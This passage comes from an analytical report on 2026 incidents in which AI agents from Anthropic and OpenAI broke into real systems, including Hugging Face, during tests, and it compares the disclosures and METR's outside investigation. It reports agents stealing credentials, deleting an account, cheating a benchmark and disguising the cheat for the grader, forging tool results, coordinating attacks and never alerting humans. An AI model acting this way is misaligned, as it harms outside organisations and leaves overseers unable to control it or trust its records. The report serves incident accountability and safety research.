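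An affected organisation needs two messages. The first can be short, giving only the system involved, the date and a contact. The second, a full account, can come weeks later. With the first message alone, Services Australia could have checked its logs and closed the weakness in August.

The American laws would not have helped much. The breach caused no death, injury or loss on the scale they require, and OpenAI has described no deception of its own staff. The three laws' incident-reporting sections do not require a developer to warn the organisation its model broke into, although other laws may. Even if the breach had counted, OpenAI's report would have gone to a state office. California's law lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as bodies that may receive a copy, but does not list foreign governments.

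## How first reports held up against later ones

Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face each published a first account of their incidents within a week of discovering them and a fuller one within the next six weeks. Comparing the accounts shows which statements in a first report readers can rely on.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker, and the company published a detailed timeline on 27 July. OpenAI published a post on 21 July, added details on 28 July, and released a longer post and a technical report on 26 August. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July and published its alignment study on 9 September.

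| Claim | First version | Later version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: incidents and runs | Three incidents, six runs | Four incidents, seven runs | The first search missed some transcripts |
| Anthropic: earliest incident | April | January | The same gap in the search |
| Anthropic: why the intrusions happened | "closer to a harness and operational failure" | The open connection, plus two forms of misalignment | Experiments on the transcripts |
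| Anthropic: the newest model's decision to stop | A hopeful sign | Possibly luck | Replays |
| Anthropic: what Opus 4.7 did to a real company | Took credentials and got into a database | Also deleted a user account | Not stated |
| Anthropic: whether product safeguards would have blocked the attacks | Yes, without a test | Yes, for the cyber classifiers | A test |
| OpenAI: the more capable model | "Pre-release" | An internal prototype never meant for release | Clarification a week later |
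| OpenAI: outsiders affected | Hugging Face | Also four accounts on four other services | Further review |
| OpenAI: first warning | No date | Late May | Review of older records |
| OpenAI: the agents' motive | To find the test's solutions | Largely to satisfy a grader they had misread | Analysis of their reasoning and messages |
| Hugging Face: the attacker | An unknown model | OpenAI's models | OpenAI's disclosure |
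| Hugging Face: number of actions | "Tens of thousands", with more than 17,000 logged | About 17,600 recovered | Reconstruction from logs |

### The incident that Anthropic's first search missed

In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search its 141,006 transcripts quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR's outside review, and one contained the fourth incident.

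The missing transcript was not among the 141,006 reviewed, so reading those more carefully would not have helped. A large number of reviewed runs is therefore weak evidence that a review was complete unless the developer also explains how it chose them. Anthropic did not find the gap through a planned check of its own search, and it might have taken much longer to notice if it had not agreed to share its transcripts with someone else.

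In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's evaluation software prevented this, and it tried seven more times. It also broke into an outsider's machine, gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the token budget ran out.

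Anthropic provisionally considers this case no more severe than the others. But the case adds a second technical fault to the July account, this one in Anthropic's own software, and it means an intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months rather than three.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

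This search was about 3,400 times as large as the first, and a run that reached the internet would usually leave an address in its transcript. But finding four known incidents again is a weak test. A search that missed 53% of all incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The search's designers also knew what those four looked like. Anthropic could better estimate the share missed by planting artificial incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

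### Anthropic's change of explanation

In July, Anthropic blamed the intrusions mainly on the test setup and said that its models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September, after replaying and editing the transcripts, it had concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that justified their actions, and had continued with their tasks despite possible harm. It admitted that its July account of the models' beliefs had relied too heavily on their written reasoning.

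The July explanation was more incomplete than false. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But the company left out the cause that reflected worse on its product, and used the explanation to contrast its case with OpenAI's.

The same July post gave readers reason for doubt on the first day. In it, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had recognised that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, but had then dismissed this concern, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

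Anthropic's optimism about its newest model did not hold up either. In July it noted that only the most recent of the three models had stopped on recognising a real target. It said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though it wanted more tests. Its later replays suggested that the model had stopped by luck. Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag test also contradicted the July pattern, though Anthropic cautions against ranking models too finely on it. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, did something severely harmful in 22% of runs, against 82% for Mythos 5.

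In July, Anthropic said, without reporting a test, that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the attacks. Its later tests supported this claim. Anthropic ran three versions of its cyber classifiers on the transcripts of the first three incidents, and all of them triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions openly described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript.

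The claim does not apply to every safeguard. Anthropic's coding product has a separate reviewer that checks actions before they run. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

Later versions can also introduce mistakes. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote that the malicious package had stayed online for about 90 minutes and that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems. The next day it corrected these to less than an hour and one system. The July post had said roughly one hour and one company's application, so it was closer to the corrected account on both points than the 9 September version was. The September study also refers only to an "evaluation partner", whereas the July post names Irregular, so anyone checking the record needs both documents.

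### OpenAI's three versions

On 21 July, OpenAI attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated the phrase the same day. A week later, OpenAI said the pre-release model was a research prototype, never intended for release. Most readers would have taken the original phrase to mean a forthcoming product.

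OpenAI added on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. This is still consistent with its later account, but the statement covered only the attack on Hugging Face. It did not cover another internal model that, according to OpenAI's technical report, regained administrator access to part of the company's own research infrastructure on 19 July. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product, although OpenAI had trained it differently and did not plan to release it.

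The list of affected outsiders also grew. The first post named only Hugging Face. On 28 July, OpenAI said that its models had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and into a few more during other evaluations. It said it had found nothing else as severe "based on our review to date". That qualification was necessary, because in mid-August OpenAI found that a model had entered the Australian Medicare portal in June, which the July review had not covered. Whether that case was as severe is debatable.

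OpenAI's first account of how it discovered the attack was misleading in a different way. The alert of 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own network, but straight after describing the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI itself had caught the attack.

Two days before that alert, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does.)

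The August report also traces the behaviour back to ordinary training in May:

- On 8 May, an agent tried and failed to reach the internet because its spreadsheet task depended on files it could not open.
- On 12 May, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- On 13 May, an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for that file.
- On 26 May, agents used six exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face.

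OpenAI says it has no evidence that the activity of 26 May was connected to the July intrusion. But its agents had been using strangers' accounts on the same platform two months before the intrusion, in training runs unrelated to hacking. The first post described a single evaluation that had gone wrong, so its readers would have looked for the problem only in cyber tests.

OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In July it wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to ExploitGym. By August, OpenAI had established that most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. Some had read online that the benchmark also checks whether a model used the intended flaw, and they expected to fail that check. They continued to attack Hugging Face, in many cases days after finding the flag. OpenAI's scorer checked only the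 flag, so the continued attacks did not improve their scores.

The first account was right that the agents were looking for solutions on Hugging Face, but wrong about the reason. If an agent is searching because it lacks the answer, the evaluator can hide the answer better. That does not help when the agent already has the answer and is searching in case the grader is stricter, so the evaluator would do better to explain the scoring.

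The agents' motives differed. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for the group. One hesitated over unauthorised harm to a real system, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval. Others read the same messages and refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". OpenAI bases much of this on the agents' written reasoning. The same kind of evidence misled Anthropic in July, so the August explanation may need revising too.

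### Hugging Face's account from the receiving side

Hugging Face published its first post before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, so the post cannot have drawn on OpenAI's account. It described an intruder that had entered through a malicious dataset, taken credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. OpenAI's later reconstruction from its agents' records matches this, dating their first command on Hugging Face's servers to Saturday 11 July and the end of the compromise to Monday 13 July. This independent agreement makes the sequence the best-supported part of the story.

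The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces the summary of the second account in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. According to that summary, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Much of the evidence came from logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over. Hugging Face retrieved some of those logs while stopping the intrusion and matched them to records from its own platform.

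Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds the daily totals to get 17,613 and points out that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July. So "over a weekend" is correct for the time inside Hugging Face, and "four and a half days" is correct for the whole campaign.

Hugging Face also corrected its first report, which had described both entry routes as ways of running code. Its timeline describes one of them as a way of reading files. Hugging Face had said clearly that it did not know what model the attacker was using, but guessed that it was either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model. The attack actually came from a developer's own test, a possibility Hugging Face had not suggested.

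A third correction concerned Modal, a company that rents out computing power. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face "quietly updated" its timeline to say that the agents had used an unprotected application belonging to a Modal customer and had not compromised Modal itself. A dated note, like those Anthropic and OpenAI added to their posts, would have made this correction easier to find.

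Several facts now have records from more than one organisation.

| Fact | One record | Another record |
|---|---|---|
| The agents stole Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face had replaced two of them during its own response | OpenAI found them among files its agents had stored |
| The agents used a particular account on another service | Hugging Face came across the account in its investigation | OpenAI identified the same account in its own |
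| The activity involved OpenAI's internal package service | Hugging Face found the service's network name | OpenAI's logs of the service |
| The agents entered through a dataset on the weekend of 11 July | Hugging Face's post of 16 July | OpenAI's records of its agents |
| The package software had unknown flaws | OpenAI's reports to JFrog, which makes the software | JFrog's release notes, which according to Willison credit OpenAI with eight |

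The last row is weaker evidence than the others because JFrog learned of the flaws from OpenAI, and some of the eight came from OpenAI's later review. But JFrog had to reproduce the problems before fixing them.

Outsiders can check some of the rest. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, draws on more than 500 files that the agents had left in public. It also repeats the early explanation that the agents were trying to get the solution to the test. OpenAI and Hugging Face gave that explanation too, but these were hardly three independent confirmations. Hugging Face had described it as an inference, and OpenAI had already given it by the time Hugging Face published its timeline.

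Two of Hugging Face's reassurances were accurate as worded but did not show how far the agents got. It said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. That count excludes the four private code repositories they downloaded from Hugging Face itself. On 16 July it said its published software was clean. OpenAI later reported that agents had altered a private source repository and proposed a change to it, though nobody merged or released the change.

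### Actions, counts and explanations

Statements about logged actions held up best. Later versions describe the package, the break-ins and the stolen credentials much as the first ones did. The main fault in the first reports was that they left things out. Anthropic's July post did not mention that Opus 4.7 had deleted a user account at the company it attacked, although the transcripts would have contained this.

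Counts changed little when the organisation already had the records. Anthropic reported in both versions of its account that fifteen systems ran Mythos 5's package, and Hugging Face's count of "more than 17,000" logged events became about 17,600 actions in a later report. The counts that changed, such as the number of incidents or affected accounts, came from searches. These counts usually rise, because a longer search can add cases and seldom removes any, so a reader can treat a first count of incidents as a minimum. For the same reason, the date of the earliest case can only move back unless an earlier report was mistaken.

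The technical explanations in the first reports held up, because an engineer can check whether a connection was open or a piece of software had a flaw. The explanations of why the models acted as they did changed at both companies, and both later versions were more worrying. Two cases are too few to prove a bias, but a developer has an obvious interest in the milder explanation, and there is usually too little evidence in the first week to rule it out.

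A developer's claim may stay the same because the developer never checked it again, so consistency doesn't prove it true. For example, the only support for OpenAI's assurance about customer data is still OpenAI's own word. The theft of credentials is better established because Hugging Face had a reason and the means to contradict OpenAI.

### Whether fast reports are worth their errors

The July disclosures did a lot of good despite their mistakes. When OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, they could connect them to a break-in because Hugging Face had announced it four days earlier. OpenAI's own post misjudged its agents' motive, but it still prompted Anthropic's review five weeks before the technical report was ready.

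Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also publicly asked OpenAI to release details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI told Fortune on 24 July that it would publish a technical report but gave no date.

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that the first post was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That reading is understandable, since the post calls the company's own models "state-of-the-art" while confessing to a break-in.

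Early errors also spread to other sources. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding had left the connection open. Willison (2026) repeated Anthropic's figures of three incidents and six runs, along with the April date, on the day Anthropic published them. Both accurately reported what Anthropic had said, but their pages still give the old version.

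The case for reporting quickly is convincing for actions, dates and technical causes, because other developers can use them at once to check their own systems. It is much weaker for a judgement about whether a model is aligned. Nobody needed that judgement in July to close a connection, and Anthropic could have waited for the results of its experiments before offering one.

Anthropic could have worded its July post so that the fourth incident, in September, would have added to its figures without forcing it to retract anything. For example, it could have written, "An AI agent selected 141,006 transcripts for us, and we have not measured how many it overlooked. So far we have found six runs in which a model broke into real systems, the earliest in April. The test machines had internet access that we did not know about. We do not yet know why the models carried on."

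## What outside investigators were allowed to see

On 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, the company agreed to let outsiders examine how its agents had behaved. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and contracted Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to join them. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

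### What OpenAI and METR agreed

OpenAI set the period under investigation. It ran from 26 June, when agents first gained administrator rights over an internal service, to 13 July, the date of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Almost all the transcripts the investigators read date from 7 July or later.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. METR concluded that it had, because an impossible task pushes an agent to look for ways to cheat. That is probably right, but it is also the only answer that shifts some of the blame from OpenAI's models to a benchmark made by others.

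The outside investigation's scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the quality of the company's own investigation.

METR took no fee. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it values at about $400,000.

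OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could describe the general terms of the work, and could tell readers if OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides had not agreed on how to describe it. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions beyond the cuts marked in the report. Those cuts include some of the background on how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100, so readers see some of them only in paraphrase.

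OpenAI commented on successive drafts as well, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response, along with correcting errors.

### How the investigators tested their own evidence

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. On that visit it supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. OpenAI's staff had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could not tell how much they were missing.

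On the second visit, the investigators estimated how much of the activity was missing from their transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced about a quarter, so most of the activity was missing from the evidence.

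The investigators said so in their draft, and OpenAI invited them back for a third visit. This time it provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main board, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a fresh sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and believe they identified the author of another six. If all 99 matches are correct, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of messages whose authors were in the set is about 95% to 99.8%. Because some transcripts had gaps, METR estimates that it could read a little over 90% of the board activity.

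This check is worth using whenever a developer chooses which transcripts a reviewer sees. The reviewer needs a random sample from a second record of the same events, such as a message board or a network log.

The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified some of their own records, because an earlier search of the smaller set had missed the falsification. If the work had ended after two days as planned, the report would have lacked its most important warning about evidence.

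### About 1,200 agents and 700 attackers

| Finding | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the main message board | A text search of OpenAI's transcripts | Agents that used only other channels do not appear |
| They sent over 70,000 messages and files | A copy of the board's storage | OpenAI took the copy after agents had gained control of the underlying system |
| About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face | An AI classifier run over every transcript | People checked only a small part of its work |
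| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified tool results | An AI classifier, with follow-up analysis | It missed some known cases |
| Agents considered alerting a human in three to six cases, and none did so | An AI classifier | It may have missed others |

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were a minority. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

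In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his summary for Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They spent the rest of their effort making the cheat look legitimate to the grader. OpenAI has since explained that the grader was not checking for this. To get results that would help the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts. One agent with a large budget acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active.

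METR found that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to let another agent email a real person, on the grounds that this would be social engineering. The same agent had found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

There were too many transcripts, and they were too long, for one person to read them all. Most ran to many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for the whole set. The investigators therefore used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading.

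The analysis agents made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

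METR saw no sign that Sol had lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed. The investigators also had little time to read the results of three of their 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, including the search on evading security checks. The counts in the table are therefore reliable to an order of magnitude. Claims that behaviors such as attempts to deceive humans were rare are less reliable, because an analyst that reads too charitably will miss those cases.

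### What the falsified records mean for evidence from logs

METR puts the share of falsified transcripts at about 7% (96 of roughly 1,300 is 7.4%). The true figure for this set is probably higher, because the classifier missed at least one known case, the agent that founded the message board.

The percentage applies only to agents that used the board, where the method spread. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and only these 96 falsified anything, about 0.5% of all transcripts would contain falsification.

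The 7% figure also does not mean that 7% of the evidence is false. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test in which the record showed a result that the command shown could not have produced. By 11 July, however, agents could make the record show one command while the machine ran another, and they could have used this to hide much more than they apparently did. METR looked for subtler cases and found none, but a good enough forgery would have escaped the search.

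Forged tool results affect totals less than they affect accounts of single runs. The total of 700 attackers would hardly change if a few dozen transcripts contained false lines. An account of what one agent did in one run could be wrong from the moment the agent took control of its tools, so it needs support from a record the agent could not reach. The agents had to set up the forgery first, and those steps remain visible in the transcript, so an evaluator can tell when to stop trusting the tool results.

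METR checked its timeline against times supplied by OpenAI. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. These clock readings were tool results, which an agent could in principle have faked. The investigators then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions and found that the clock readings were accurate to within seconds and the estimates between them to within a few minutes.

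The agents do not seem to have tampered with their written reasoning. They aimed to fool a grader that they expected to read their actions, and a search for attempts to manipulate the reasoning found none. But even unaltered reasoning can misstate why a model acted, as Anthropic's study of its own incidents showed.

OpenAI made the copy of the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that ran the board, so they could have altered the messages before they were copied. METR thinks this is unlikely, since the agents had little reason to do it, but cannot rule it out.

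### What the investigation added to OpenAI's account

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood's document concentrates on how the agents worked together, while OpenAI's covers events from before the attack to the days after it.

OpenAI's 26 August summary does not give the number of agents or mention falsified transcripts. That information comes from the outside investigation, which also found that no agent tried to warn a human. This finding matters to anyone who hopes that some agents in a large group will report the others.

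On other points, the investigators confirmed OpenAI's account. An internal research model, called "IM1" in OpenAI's summary and "HPIM" in METR's report, did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about 5% of it. METR adds that neither model was helpful-only.

The agreement between OpenAI's report and the outside assessment is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries would be, because both teams used OpenAI's records and OpenAI acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their job did not include checking its claims.

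The two accounts differ in how they explain the incident. OpenAI's summary calls looking up solutions online a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' worries about the grader. METR gives more weight to the grader, and found that the agents seemed more interested in learning how it worked than in stealing solutions.

METR and OpenAI also disagree about how many Hugging Face credentials the agent found. Both quote the same agent celebrating the discovery on 10 July, but METR writes that it had found two that worked, whereas OpenAI counts 14 and says the agent had confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. The difference matters little to the overall story, but it means that METR's report does not settle how many users were exposed.

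The investigators had no access to the model itself, which was the largest gap in what they could see. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not replay a transcript with one detail changed, the method that overturned Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents. Their conclusions about why the agents acted as they did are based on the agents' written reasoning. The encrypted weights still exist, so OpenAI could allow the experiment later in an isolated setting.

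The period that outside investigators were allowed to examine also excludes much of what happened. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and after 13 July they compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The public has only OpenAI's account of both periods. The second may be more serious for safety, because it concerns whether a developer can keep control of the systems on which it trains and tests its models.

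### The dispute over independence

OpenAI announced the work on 29 July as a "third-party assessment". By 26 August, OpenAI was calling it an "independent investigation" in its summary, a term METR also uses. Critics object that work done under these conditions is not independent.

In a long comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that OpenAI gets the good publicity of an outside inquiry without the scrutiny, because OpenAI could redact the text and METR relies on its goodwill for access to the next incident. The commenter praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms. They preferred the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes, with AI companies legally required to submit to investigation after a serious incident.

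Another LessWrong commenter objected more to the scale of the investigation, saying that it involved too few people and too few questions, lacked access to the main model, and relied on analysis by a model that had joined the attack. The commenter argued that such analysis would fail completely if the models really were working together against their developers. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the new details of the incident scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

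The investigators concede in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and redaction. But they stand by their substantive claims. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and supplying more data when asked, and think the exercise sets an excellent precedent.

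That footnote is the best evidence on either side. It confirms that the pressure the critics describe was real and affected the text, but it doesn't show which passages were affected. Few evaluators admit that such pressure changed what they wrote. Readers can't correct for softened wording without seeing the earlier drafts. METR could help next time by negotiating the right to publish a list of the changes the developer requested.

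The terms also gave the investigators some leverage, because they could state the limits of their evidence in print. METR offered to go ahead with a report saying that most of the relevant transcripts were missing, but OpenAI chose to provide them, which led to the discovery of the falsified records. The terms left the investigators free to speak in their own names as well. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

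"Independent" is too strong a word for this project, because OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the dates, held the data and could cut the text. The findings that embarrassed OpenAI deserve considerable trust because they were reported despite this control, while the favourable ones, such as the rarity of attempts to deceive humans, deserve less. The investigation provides no support for OpenAI on the questions left out of scope.

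According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has a list of 44 incidents in which a leading developer's agents did something their users did not want, escaped from a test or made up results. For the worst incidents, METR wants outside researchers to lead or review the investigation, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. OpenAI allowed neither in this case. In testimony to the U.S. Senate on 30 September, METR's president discussed the Hugging Face attack, similar behaviour across the industry and how to anticipate future incidents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

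### METR's work with Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic gave METR better terms for reviewing Anthropic's own incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff.

The difference in time is even larger per run, because Anthropic's known incidents involved only seven runs. At OpenAI, three people working 12 hours a day for six days would have had about ten minutes for each of the 1,300 transcripts. With weeks to spend on a few runs, people can read the important passages themselves and use AI only to search for more cases. The agreement had already proved useful by August, when Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting material for METR.

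More time doesn't remove METR's dependence on Anthropic's goodwill. Anthropic decides whether METR sees the company's next incident, and METR regularly assesses its models.

METR also plans to review AISI's July incident. AISI has no model to sell, so the commercial pressure is weaker, but the two organisations do similar work and need access from the same developers. Such a reviewer understands the technical choices well but may be slow to criticise a practice it shares, such as relying on a developer's training to keep an agent within bounds. The review would be more useful if METR could see how AISI decided to allow open internet access, since the published counts already show what the agents did with it.

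### Agreeing with a conclusion and faulting the argument

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports under similar rules on redaction. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers one section of the August report, on the danger that AI systems could speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

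METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's reviews of earlier Anthropic risk reports, in October 2025 and March 2026, likewise accepted the company's conclusion but criticized its argument.

A developer can truthfully report such a review as agreement, and many readers will look no further. This matters because a conclusion can be right today for reasons that will not last. If the risk is low because the models are below a threshold, it may rise as soon as they cross it. If they may already have crossed it, the developer is relying on something else to keep the risk low, and readers need to know what that is and whether it will hold for the next model.

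The same thing could happen with a cyber evaluation. Suppose a developer argues that its new model is safe to release because it failed a difficult range and the classifiers block attacks. An outside reviewer finds that the token budget on the range was far too small, but that the classifiers work well, and so can agree that the risk from the product is low. The headline "outside reviewer agrees risk is low" will still be on the developer's website if someone steals the weights or the developer loosens the classifiers in the next version, but the failed range test will then offer no reassurance.
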